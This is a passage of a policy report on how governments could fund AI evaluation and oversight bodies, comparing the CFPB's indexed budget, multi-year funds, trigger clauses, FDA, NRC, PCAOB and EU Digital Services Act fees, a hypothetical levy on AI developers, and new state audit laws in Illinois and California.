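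The original formula, in the U.S. Code's *Funding; penalties and fines*, set the ceiling from fiscal 2013 at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses. The ceiling rises each year with an index of pay and benefits for state and local government workers. The adjustment includes only "the percent increase, if any", so a fall in the index cannot lower the ceiling. The 2009 expenses were already known when Congress passed the law, so the Federal Reserve could not raise the ceiling by spending more later.

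As intended, the index raised the ceiling without a new vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026), the ceiling rose from $598 million in fiscal 2013 to an expected $823 million in fiscal 2025, an increase of 38%, or about 2.7% a year.

Opponents first attacked the formula in court. Trade associations representing payday lenders and other credit businesses argued that the Constitution requires Congress to control spending more closely, as Justia's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024) explains. The Supreme Court rejected the argument 7–2 in May 2024, ruling that a standing source of money outside the yearly process is a valid appropriation. The decision left Congress free to change the formula.

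Congress did so in July 2025, when it lowered the 12% limit to 6.5%. The ceiling for fiscal 2025 dropped from $823 million to $446 million, less in nominal dollars than the $498 million allowed in fiscal 2011. The ceiling is still indexed to pay, but at 2.7% a year it would take about 23 years to return to $823 million. The House had wanted a limit of 5%, or about $249 million, with no yearly adjustment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding* (2025).

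Congress cut the ceiling in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget law that needs only a simple majority in the Senate because opponents cannot filibuster it. Mogilnicki and Bartholomew (2025), in *What's next for CFPB after big beautiful funding cuts*, quote Republicans who said the cut would save over $2 billion and make the bureau "fiscally responsible". Senators who tried to remove the cut needed a three-fifths majority to waive a budget rule, and they failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Title III*.

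By then the CFPB was also short of money because its new head, Russell Vought, had requested no more for the rest of the fiscal year. President Trump had put Vought, the White House budget director, in charge after firing the previous director in February 2025. The previous director had already drawn $494 million for the first half of the fiscal year, and Vought called the bureau's reserves excessive. The reserves fell from $350 million in April to $115 million in September.

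In November 2025 the Justice Department offered a legal reason for the CFPB to request no money. The law funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and the Federal Reserve was running at a loss. A federal judge rejected the argument in December and called the supposed lapse in funding "manufactured", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules*. Vought then requested $145 million for the quarter ending in March 2026. The MortgagePoint's *Vought Requests $145M in Federal Reserve Funding for CFPB* (2026) relayed a report that this was a little over half of what the bureau used to need for a quarter, and that the bureau's bank examinations had stopped.

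A second judge ruled in March 2026 that "earnings" means revenue, not profit. He ordered the bureau to keep requesting money, with no end date (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*). The bureau appealed in May. In September, a third judge found the attempt to halt the funding unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

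These rulings kept the bureau funded, but they could not require Vought to request much money. Mondaq's *Fed Transfers Funds To CFPB For Agency Operations* reports that his next request was for $75.8 million, and he said the bureau could manage with less. Congress had already cut the bureau's funding ceiling by almost half, and Vought requested $220.8 million in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, less than half of the reduced ceiling.

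The CFPB's staff fell from 1,758 in fiscal 2024 to 1,174 in March 2026. In a court filing that month, the CFPB (2026) proposed keeping 556 of them, including 77 of the 350 people who supervised financial companies. In June an appeals court asked the trial judge to reconsider her order against mass layoffs, partly because of changes to the bureau's funding, including its lower ceiling (Mealey's, *Divided D.C. Circuit Grants Limited Remand In CFPB Firings Injunction Appeal*, 2026).

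A guaranteed minimum would have helped more than the ceiling did. Waters's July 2026 *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–35* proposed requiring the Federal Reserve to transfer at least the old 12% every year. The director could then no longer cut off the bureau's funding by requesting nothing, though he could still leave the money unspent, and a later Congress could repeal the minimum.

The indexed formula therefore protected the budget from inflation but not from a hostile majority in Congress or a director who wanted a smaller agency. Few funding designs could protect against both. CAISI, by contrast, has support from both parties but is still waiting for Congress to pass an increase. An index would avoid this kind of delay, since CAISI's budget would grow unless Congress voted to stop it.

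### Money that lasts longer than a year

American appropriations differ in how long an agency has to commit the money, usually by hiring someone or signing a contract. One-year money expires at the end of the fiscal year, multi-year money lasts for a stated period, and no-year money lasts until the agency has spent it. The CFPB's transfers are no-year money, and the bureau can put money it doesn't yet need into government bonds.

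A multi-year fund gives a body more choice over when to spend its money, but no extra money. The body could, for example, hold some back for a month in which several companies released new models. Suppose a legislature provides $60 million for three years, and the programme costs $20 million in the first year, with compute costs growing 1.5-fold a year. In annual instalments of $20 million, the body could afford 100%, then 87%, then 73% of its programme. With all $60 million available from the start, it could run the full programme for two years but would have only 62% of what it needed in the third. Running the full programme for all three years would cost $70.5 million.

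Standing teams need multi-year funds because their commitments last longer than a fiscal year. CAISI can appoint people for up to four years, but it doesn't know what it will be able to pay them in the second year. Engineers build tests for models that may come out after the current budget expires. A contract for secure computing is hard to negotiate if the buyer can promise only twelve months of funding. AISI's four-year settlement gave its managers more notice of their budget, although the budget stayed flat.

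In August 2022 Congress gave the IRS about $79 billion to spend by September 2031, on top of its yearly appropriations. This was one of the largest multi-year funds on record. More than half was for enforcement, where the agency had lost almost a third of its staff in the previous decade.

Congress took back about $1.4 billion of the IRS's multi-year fund in 2023 and $20.2 billion in March 2024, mostly from enforcement. A year later, the law extending the 2024 terms through fiscal 2025 repeated the $20.2 billion cut, leaving $37.6 billion, a little under half of the original fund. Congress had also held the yearly appropriation at about $12.3 billion for three years, so the IRS used part of the fund for running costs instead of rebuilding.

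A legislature taking back money like this can generally take only what the agency has not yet committed. Most of a ten-year fund stays uncommitted for years, which makes it easy to cut, and the CFPB's reserves similarly gave Vought a reason to request nothing. An evaluation body could protect its money by signing long contracts early, but it might then be stuck with computing or software that no longer suits the models it has to test. A three- or four-year fund, with new money added each year, would put less money at risk at any one time.

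Project grants have the opposite weakness, because they end soon after the work begins. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, along with three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Three researchers used public documents to code separately who controlled each project's design, computing, funding and model access, then resolved their disagreements.

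All 12 projects depended on resources with an end date, such as research grants, free credits from technology companies, or places in a joint exercise. The team behind IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, had to apply to five sources for credits. Sunbird AI in Uganda controlled its design and its computing, using a foundation grant that paid for about 20 hours of processor time in one study. The grant was enough for a good study but would not pay for testing the next year's models. Adan and colleagues looked for a standing organisation with dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, and found none that documented all three. Kenya's AI safety institute came closest, lacking only the dedicated computing.

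The paper concludes that project funding can produce good individual evaluations but is "poorly suited" to sustaining independent evaluation. An evaluator on a project grant cannot easily retest models after updates, and expertise disperses when the team breaks up. The paper recommends multi-year funding, dedicated computing and control over what to test.

The evidence fits the argument but does not prove it. The 12 projects are not a representative sample, and a resource missing from the public record may still exist. The study also has no comparison group of similar African projects with multi-year funding, so it cannot show how much longer-term funding would help. It does show that grants can protect independence while they last. The researchers counted a grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder could not withdraw it at will, but counted a technology company's free credits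 as only partly so.

### Trigger clauses

A trigger clause requires a review, or releases extra money, when a body's workload passes a stated threshold. It suits costs that rise suddenly, which an index based on last year's prices would miss.

The CFPB's law originally had a weak trigger for extra funding. If the director decided that the bureau's funding ceiling was too low and reported this to the president and the appropriations committees, the report activated an authorization of up to $200 million for that year. The provision covered only fiscal 2010 to 2014, and Congress still had to appropriate the money. The bureau never asked for it. A stronger clause would set aside the money in advance and release it once the threshold was passed, without another vote.

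It is easy to pick a funding threshold that is met every year or never. Suppose the body gets extra money in any year with at least 20 new models. If the count includes every model above the EU's compute threshold, Kumar and Manning's median forecasts exceed 20 in every year from 2025 to 2028. If it includes only models close in size to the largest training run so far, the forecast stays below 20, and the body would never get the extra money.

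A count of models also does not include new versions and new dangers, which raised the work in the earlier example from 180 sets of tests to 300. A better clause might provide $50,000 for each set of tests above 200, up to $5 million a year. The body in that example would receive the full $5 million even though the number of models had not changed.

The trigger could also depend on the quality of the tests. For example, if more than a tenth of agent runs reached the token limit while still making progress, the body would have to tell legislators how much it would cost to let those runs finish. An outside auditor should check any such figure, because the body could otherwise lower its own token limit to get more money.

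### The case against automatic growth

Automatic growth weakens the control that yearly votes give a legislature. Congress can still question the CFPB's director, and congressional auditors check the accounts every year. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the law exempts the transfers from review by the appropriations committees. This objection is stronger for the EU AI Office, which has enforcement powers, than for AISI or CAISI.

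When a legislature gives up control of a budget, that control may also pass to one person. The CFPB's requests reached $729 million in fiscal 2024 under one director, and its next leader requested nothing for three consecutive quarters. The Congressional Research Service suggests that such swings may come from the unusual funding structure combined with the director's near-total control of the budget. An evaluation body with an indexed budget would need protection against this, such as a minimum transfer or a board that must approve large cuts.

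An automatic budget may also reduce the pressure to economise. If the index follows a body's own testing costs, a cheaper method lowers next year's budget, so managers have little reason to look for one. The CFPB's record is some evidence to the contrary. It requested less than its ceiling every year through fiscal 2024, and its spending, adjusted for rising pay and other costs, did not pass the fiscal 2017 level until 2024. But its leaders wanted a smaller agency for part of that time, so its restraint is weak evidence of how an expanding evaluation body would behave.

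A legislature can restore some of that pressure by subtracting a fixed percentage from the index each year. British regulators long used this kind of rule for utility prices, letting companies raise them by inflation minus a set amount and keep any further savings. In the $20 million example, costs rise by about 19% a year when compute costs grow 1.5-fold. A budget that rose five percentage points less each year would reach $29.6 million after three years, 88% of what the original methods would cost. The body could close the gap with staged testing or cheaper marking, and spend any further savings on more tests.

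An expiry date would give legislators another chance to change the formula. The indexing rule could end after four years unless they renewed it. They might miss that deadline too, so the law should specify what happens if they do. Keeping the budget at its last indexed level would do much less damage than returning it to the original $20 million.

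## Fees and levies on AI developers

A government can fund AI evaluation and oversight by charging the companies that build the models, through a user fee, a levy or a tax. Indexing and multi-year funds change how a budget grows, but taxpayers still pay for it.

A user fee is a charge on a regulated firm for a service or review it receives. A levy is a compulsory charge on all firms in an industry to pay for its oversight, whether or not the overseer reviews them that year. A general tax raises money for the treasury, and the legislature decides how to spend it.

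| Charge | Who pays | What the revenue rises with | Can the overseer keep it without an appropriation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User fee | A firm that wants or needs a review | The number and cost of reviews | Only if the law says so |
| Levy | Every firm in the industry, often above a minimum size | The overseer's budget, or the firms' products, users or revenue | Only if the law says so |
| General tax | Anyone who does the taxed activity | The taxed activity | No |

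For a body like CAISI, the last column matters as much as the amount. If Congress has to release the fees every year, a late spending bill can delay them just as it delays an ordinary appropriation.

### Drug-review fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine can be sold, and drug companies have paid part of the cost of its reviews since the 1990s. Congress has to renew the fees every five years. The current law runs to September 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

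FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists a charge of about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data, half as much for one without, and $442,213 a year for each approved product. The application charge is a user fee. The product charge works like a levy because a company owes it even in a year when it submits nothing for review. By law, application charges must provide 20% of the revenue and product charges 80%.

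Application fees alone would be an unreliable source of income. The number of paid applications, counted in full-fee equivalents, fell from 82 in 2015 to 45 in 2022. Figures in FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* show that application fees for 2023 brought in $160 million, 39% below target. Product fees slightly exceeded their target, so the total was only 4% short.

FDA works out the total before it sets the individual fees. It starts from a base amount and adds six adjustments, two of which were zero for fiscal 2026:

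$$\$1{,}434.4\text{m} + \$72.2\text{m} + \$4.0\text{m} + \$0 + \$4.9\text{m} + \$0 + \$40.6\text{m} \approx \$1{,}556\text{m}$$

The additions cover, in order, inflation, hiring and keeping scientists, extra workload, new posts that FDA has promised to fill, the agency's reserve, and non-pay costs. The next year's base is this total minus the reserve and non-pay items, so most increases compound. The target rose from $1,310 million in 2023 to $1,556 million in 2026, or about 5.9% a year.

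The inflation adjustment combines FDA's own pay costs with consumer prices in the Washington area, each averaged over three years and weighted by its share of drug-review spending:

$$5.45\% \times 0.63 + 4.32\% \times 0.37 \approx 5.03\%$$

This rate is about three times the 1.7% that NIST added for its AI programme, mainly because it is tied to what FDA pays its staff. But it is designed for an agency that spends mostly on staff. If the budget in the earlier worked example grew by 5.9% a year, the body could afford 71% of its programme after three years of 1.5-fold compute growth, compared with 59% on a flat budget.

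The workload adjustment is closer to what an AI evaluation body needs. FDA forecasts how many applications, meetings and reports it will handle, and uses staff time records to estimate how many people that will take. Managers then check whether FDA could use extra money that year, and FDA converts any posts they approve into a dollar amount. The adjustment added $23.9 million for 2024 but nothing for 2026, because FDA expected to pay for any extra staff that year out of its normal collections.

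A similar forecast for AI would have to cover new models, new versions and the length of agent runs. FDA bases its forecasts on years of records from a fairly stable process, and no AI body has such records. An AI body could easily copy the managers' check, however, which guards against collecting money for people the body can't hire.

FDA had this problem in fiscal 2025, when it filled only 24 of the 82 new posts it had planned and its unspent fees grew. By law, it must hold between 10 and 14 weeks of operating costs in reserve and lower fees when it has more. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports that the application fee fell by 1.7% for 2027 and the product fee by 5.7%, even though the base rose by almost 6%. The fees probably fell because the reserve had grown too large, which FDA had warned could lead to a reduction.

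By statute, FDA can spend the fees it collects only to the extent that appropriations acts allow. In seven of the years between 1998 and 2009, it collected more than those acts specified. The excess, $78.9 million, is still in its accounts, and FDA says its ability to use the money "remains uncertain". Congress later changed the wording so that all collections count as appropriated.

The statute also protects the taxpayer-funded part of the budget. FDA must refund the fees unless Congress gives it at least as much for salaries and expenses as in 1997, adjusted for consumer prices. FDA must also spend a minimum amount of non-fee money on drug review. That minimum rose from $148 million in 1997 to $295 million in 2026.

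### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors and other users of nuclear material. The law requires it to recover about 100% of its budget, excluding the cost of certain activities, from applicants and licensees.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) shows how the NRC calculated the amount it had to collect in fees. Congress provided $971.5 million. After subtracting $152.6 million of exclusions and making small billing adjustments, the NRC had $818.8 million to collect. It expected 23% of this to come from charges for particular jobs, such as reviewing a licence application, and 77% from annual fees, a split close to FDA's. The annual fee for each operating power reactor is about $5.6 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License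 Fees*.

The NRC bills for particular jobs by the hour. Its hourly rate covers overheads as well as pay, and rose from $318 to $337 for 2026. The main reason was the loss of about 121 staff who worked directly on reviews and inspections, which meant the overheads were spread over fewer hours. If an AI evaluation body used the same method, developers who hired away its engineers would raise their own bills.

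Applicants usually pay separately for outside contractors who work on a review. An AI oversight body could handle computing the same way, running the tests it needs and charging the developer for the tokens. If the cost of a test tripled, the developer's bill would triple too, with no need for an index and no one-year delay.

But charging fees to recover a cost does not give an agency permission to spend the money. Congress sets the NRC's budget first, and the fees then recover it. The fiscal 2026 budget became law in January, while the fee rule came out in June and took effect on 17 August, about six weeks before the fiscal year ended. If a review cost far more than planned, billing more for it would not raise the NRC's spending limit for that year. An AI body would need a law that let it spend what it billed for computing as it went along.

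Cost recovery can also lead to complaints about price. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed caps on its service fees, and the 2026 rule applies them to requests that end in a final safety evaluation. A cap makes the applicant's bill predictable and puts pressure on the staff to finish. If the work costs more than the cap, other licensees will probably have to cover the difference through their annual fees, which make up whatever service fees do not recover. A cap on AI evaluation fees would work worst for an unusually capable model, which is the most likely to need extra testing.

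### The audit regulator's support fee

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. It is a nonprofit corporation whose budget needs the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (PCAOB 2025), but it does not have to wait for an appropriation.

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy called the "accounting support fee". The businesses whose accounts are audited, and whose investors rely on the audits, pay this fee instead of the audit firms that the PCAOB inspects. For 2026, public companies owe $280.3 million and brokers and dealers owe $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. The closest AI equivalent would be a small charge on large companies that buy AI services, which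 would spread the cost over many more payers than a charge on developers.

The PCAOB's budget does not go through Congress, but the SEC still approved a 9.4% cut to it in January 2026, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The fee fell 18%, from $374.9 million to $306 million, as Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026* reports, and the PCAOB planned to lose 47 of its 864 posts. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers", according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.

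The PCAOB lost funding because the officials who control its budget wanted it to spend less, not because the payers had run out of money. Much the same happened to the CFPB under a different funding formula. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* points out that a 9.4% reduction is not a major cut, but it is still about three times what 3% inflation would take from a flat budget in a year.

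### The Digital Services Act fee

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision. The European Commission divides the cost among them according to each service's average number of monthly users (General Court of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). EU law reserves the money for that supervision. The AI Office, by contrast, relies on the general EU budget.

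The act also caps each provider's fee at a share of its worldwide net income, which The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) gives as 0.05%, so a provider that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta and TikTok argued in court that profitable companies carried the cost of supervising loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*.

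On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on procedural grounds. The Commission had put its method for counting users in an annex to each decision. The court held that the method was essential to the fee and therefore belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission adopts under powers granted by the law. The annulled decisions dated from 27 November 2023 (de la Vega, 2025, *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*), so the dispute had already lasted almost two years.

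Neither Meta nor TikTok got its money back. The court found no error in their obligation to pay and kept the decisions in force while the Commission replaced them, for at most 12 months after the judgments became final. The two sides had two months and ten days to appeal, so the 12 months could not end before late November 2026. *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (Brussels Signal, 2025) reports that the Commission said the ruling required only a "formal correction" and that Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024. TikTok said it would closely follow work on the new delegated act.

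Both companies sued over the fee, even though the amounts were tiny for companies of their size. An AI levy based on users, tokens or training compute would depend on a similar count. Lawmakers could avoid this particular legal challenge by putting the counting method in the law.

| System | Who pays | What determines the total | Who controls the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug fees | Drug companies | Last year's base, adjusted for pay, prices, workload and reserves | Congress |
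| NRC fees | Reactor operators and other licensees | The budget Congress enacts, minus exclusions | Congress |
| PCAOB support fee | Public companies, brokers and dealers | The board's approved budget | The SEC |
| Digital Services Act fee | Very large platforms and search engines | The Commission's supervision costs, with a ceiling based on each provider's income | The Commission, for supervision only |

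Each of the four schemes starts with the cost of oversight and divides it among the companies that pay, rather than taking a fixed percentage of the industry's revenue. But the EU ceiling can limit what a provider pays.

### Proposals for AI

User fees would fit best where developers need a regulator's permission. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a permission system for frontier AI, based on how American regulators certify aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training a model above a large compute threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. The regulator would check the results, then issue a document stating how the developer could deploy the model and which precautions it had to keep taking.

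The regulator could charge at each of these stages. FDA does not accept an application until the company has paid, so a company cannot avoid the fee if it wants to sell its drug. CAISI and AISI cannot require payment in this way, because developers let them test models voluntarily. A developer could avoid a large fee by declining the test. A levy would solve this problem, since a company would owe the same amount whether or not it cooperated, but imposing one would require a new law.

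In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue for taxes instead, to discourage harmful activity, share out AI's costs and gains, and pay for regulators, whose work is often underfunded. They survey taxes on company profits, AI services, and particular activities such as electricity use. Tax authorities already know how to collect and audit such taxes, and companies know how to file them.

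Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can also pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which makes it easier to enact than most regulation. But a tax passed this way may not last, since Congress also used reconciliation to cut the CFPB's funding ceiling.

The political proposals that Faivre and Cen describe are mostly for other purposes. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. Virginia's legislature has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. None of these, as described, sets money aside for testing models.

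An AI tax is a less reliable way to fund oversight than Faivre and Cen suggest when they call it a "steady source of revenue." An evaluation body gets nothing from a general tax until the legislature appropriates some of the proceeds, and AI companies' revenue has been very unsteady.

### What a $100 million levy would look like

If the United States raised $100 million a year from OpenAI and Anthropic, it would collect ten times CAISI's appropriation and a little more than the $84 million IFP estimates the center needs.

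The two companies' revenue figures come from press reports, and nobody has published audited versions. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) on a single one. Together they give about $135 billion, so the levy would take

$$\frac{\$0.1\text{bn}}{\$135\text{bn}} \approx 0.074\%$$

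of revenue, or 74 cents for every $1,000 of sales. OpenAI would pay about $52 million and Anthropic about $48 million. Anthropic's share would be roughly a quarter of the yearly average it expects to invest in its arrangement with Accenture.

Annualised revenue usually means recent sales scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than actual sales over the past twelve months. A levy on revenue from the last audited year would therefore need a higher rate to raise $100 million.

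OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). Under a levy of 0.074% of revenue, OpenAI's payment would have risen from $15 million to $52 million in about a year. The table compares a levy that takes a fixed share of revenue with one that raises a fixed $100 million, on the simplifying assumption that Anthropic grew at the same pace as OpenAI.

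| Situation | Combined revenue | Raised at a fixed 0.074% | Rate needed to raise $100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, under this assumption | $39bn | $29m | 0.26% |
| 2026, as reported | $135bn | $100m | 0.07% |
| Revenue then halves | $67.5bn | $50m | 0.15% |
| Only Anthropic pays | $65bn | $48m | 0.15% |

With a fixed rate, the body's income would have more than tripled in a year, far faster than the body could hire, and a slump would then halve that income. Dangerous models would still exist in a slump, and developers short of money might spend less on their own safety work. With a fixed sum, the body would keep its $100 million in the slump, and the companies' rate would double, but only to 0.15%.

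The four existing systems all work more like the fixed sum, which is also the better choice for AI. Someone would still have to decide each year how much the body needs, though a rule tied to the cost of evaluations could determine much of the amount. A reserve would help when a payment was late. On a budget of $100 million, a reserve at FDA's maximum of 14 weeks would hold $27 million, about half of what the body would lose in a year if one of the two companies stopped paying.

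A profit-based ceiling like the EU's would not work here. Raising $100 million at 0.05% of net income would require the two companies to make a combined profit of $200 billion, which is more than their reported revenue. A developer that spent all its income on new data centres would pay nothing.

### Influence of the payers

People often object that a regulator will go easy on the companies that pay for it. Companies that pay the drug fees can gain influence by helping to shape the fee programme. FDA consulted them on the latest five-year programme, along with patient groups, consumer advocates and health professionals, and it agreed with industry on how to develop the workload adjustment. The programme comes with performance goals, and FDA lists missing them as one of its financial risks.

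The companies that pay the fees also benefit from limits on how FDA can spend them. Fees can pay for reviewing applications, meeting companies, and monitoring the safety of approved drugs. They cannot pay for most checks on whether companies follow the rules after approval, or reviews of advertisements once marketing has begun. FDA says it may cut other activities to meet the spending minimum for drug review when appropriations do not keep up with pay and prices. Fees can therefore shift an agency's work towards what the payers want done quickly, even if no reviewer changes a decision to please a company.

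It is harder to tell whether fees also lead FDA to approve drugs it should reject. A company that dislikes a decision cannot withhold its payment, because it owes the annual fee for its existing products regardless, and FDA pools the fees instead of crediting them to particular reviews. The companies' best chance to press for changes comes every five years, when Congress must renew the law. A permanent AI levy would remove that deadline, but also a regular opportunity to correct the formula.

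Voluntary support gives a developer more influence than a levy does, because the developer can stop giving credits after a harsh report but is legally required to keep paying a levy. The law could also require the levy to fund retests, incident investigations and tests of safeguards, not only the pre-release reviews that developers want finished.

### Few payers, small firms and free models

FDA's levy has many payers. The agency wanted to raise $1,245 million from product fees in 2026, which at the fee per product means about 2,800 products, so losing any one of them would barely affect its revenue. The AI levy in the example has only two payers, so a lawsuit or bankruptcy could put half the budget at risk.

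The General Court set a useful precedent when it kept the EU fees in force while the Commission corrected them, and a law could require companies to pay a fee while they dispute it. Including Google, Meta, xAI and the large cloud companies would also spread the risk, but lawmakers would have to define AI revenue. Faivre and Cen consider this problem for a tax on electricity, and ask whether the power used for ordinary search results counts as AI use if the searches produce training data. A company that adds AI to an advertising business could report almost any figure for its AI revenue. Charging a share of total revenue would be simpler, but companies would then pay for sales unrelated to AI.

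A small firm would owe far more under a flat fee per model than under a levy on sales. If a body raised $100 million a year from fees on 15 frontier models, each review would cost $6.7 million. A start-up with $10 million in sales would owe two-thirds of its revenue for one review, compared with $7,400 under the 0.074% levy. If firms with sales below $100 million were exempt from the levy, the body would lose less than $74,000 per firm, so there is little reason to charge them.

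FDA and the NRC already make exceptions of this kind. FDA waives the application fee for the first drug from a company with fewer than 500 employees, and small firms pay a quarter of the standard fee for most medical-device applications, according to figures from RAPS. The NRC charges developers of advanced reactors $154 an hour for certain work, less than half its normal rate, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. The NRC also exempts nonprofit universities and gives small licensees a discount, at a total cost of $24.1 million in 2026. Congress excludes these sums from fee recovery, so taxpayers cover them rather than other licensees.

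Free models are harder to charge for. A developer that publishes its weights may earn little from a model that thousands of people download and run on their own computers. A levy on revenue would then raise little, and a count of users would leave out most of those people. Training compute is easier to measure and does not depend on sales, and *Certified Safe* already uses it to decide which models need approval. But a charge on compute could be a heavy burden for a university or nonprofit that trains a large model and gives it away.

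Some developers are also outside the government's reach. CAISI has assessed Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, and probably could not have collected a fee from their makers. A pooled levy could pay for such tests, since FDA and the PCAOB show that a firm's fee need not be spent on overseeing that firm. American developers might fairly object to paying for tests of their competitors' products. Since the tests serve national security, general taxation seems a better way to fund them.

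### Whether fees replace appropriations

A legislature may respond to new fee income by cutting the funding it provides from general taxation. The FDA's figures suggest that this can happen slowly. In 1998, the agency collected $118 million in drug fees, less than the $148 million of other money it had spent on drug review the year before. By fiscal 2024, fees covered 78% of the cost of drug review ($1,377 million of $1,772 million).

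That growth came mostly from higher fees, though the rest of the budget also grew in cash terms until recently. Spending from sources other than fees, calculated by subtracting fee spending from total costs, fell 9%, from $435 million in 2023 to $395 million in 2024, while fee spending rose 10%. The comparison is rough because it covers only one year and Congress changed which building costs the fees could cover during that period.

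The law would have allowed a much larger fall in non-fee spending on drug review. The minimum was $279 million in 2024, almost 30% less than FDA's actual non-fee spending. Because the minimum has risen only with consumer prices since 1997 and the programme has grown much faster, the minimum now protects only a small part of the programme.

The risk that a levy would replace existing government funding is modest for CAISI. If Congress introduced a $100 million levy and cancelled the center's entire $10 million appropriation, its budget would still grow by $90 million. The risk is greater for AISI because its planned £60 million a year comes from the Treasury, and a £60 million levy could replace that money and leave its budget unchanged.

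A minimum contribution from taxpayers would address this, but under FDA's version, the agency has to refund drug fees if Congress gives it too little for salaries and expenses. FDA then loses both sources of money because of a decision it did not make. The threat of refunds works only as long as drug companies and members of Congress care about keeping reviews on schedule. AI developers might be happy to get their money back, so an AI levy should continue even if the appropriation falls short.

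## Audits paid for by developers

Even with a levy, a public body does the testing and the government sets its budget. Lawmakers can instead require each developer to hire a private auditor, a non-government organisation that checks the developer's systems or practices and reports on them. The cost then stays out of the public budget and grows with the developer's work. In the earlier example, where a $10 million testing programme needs an extra $6.8 million after three years, developers would pay the increase instead of taxpayers.

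### The audit laws and bills

Illinois became the first American state to require such audits on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. The state House had passed the bill 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The requirement applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

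An Illinois auditor mainly examines a company's practices. Each developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows it and has adequate internal controls. Neither law firm's summary lists a duty to test the models. An auditor could confirm, without repeating any tests, that a developer ran the chemical-weapons tests it had promised, so the law may do little to reduce the work of public evaluation bodies.

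The state can charge large developers a small levy to cover a share of the cost of administering the act, but the agency that collects it mostly handles incident reports and company disclosures. The survey of audit laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists no authority in Illinois that approves auditors. Officials would also struggle to judge an auditor's work, because the developer sends them only a redacted copy of the report.

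A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Specialists surveyed by Stein and colleagues estimated that a thorough audit of one advanced model would take 45 to 425 person-months. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year per person, that would cost $1.3 million to $12.4 million. Checking a company's compliance should cost less, but if Illinois audits ever became that thorough, the penalty could be cheaper than the audit.

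California has started with the auditors. Its SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026 according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the same agency by 2029. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, whereas Illinois will require audits a year before California's deadline for registering auditors.

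The agency estimated that running the AB 1405 programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The estimate was for a July 2025 version of the bill, which also let the public report misconduct by auditors. The top of the range equals CAISI's whole appropriation, although California's register covers auditors of all kinds of AI. The 2025 version created a fund for the work, but the California Legislature's *AB 1405* let the agency spend it only "upon appropriation by the Legislature", so a late or small budget could hold up this money too. For SB 813, Kalkar and colleagues name the agency responsible but mention no money for the job.

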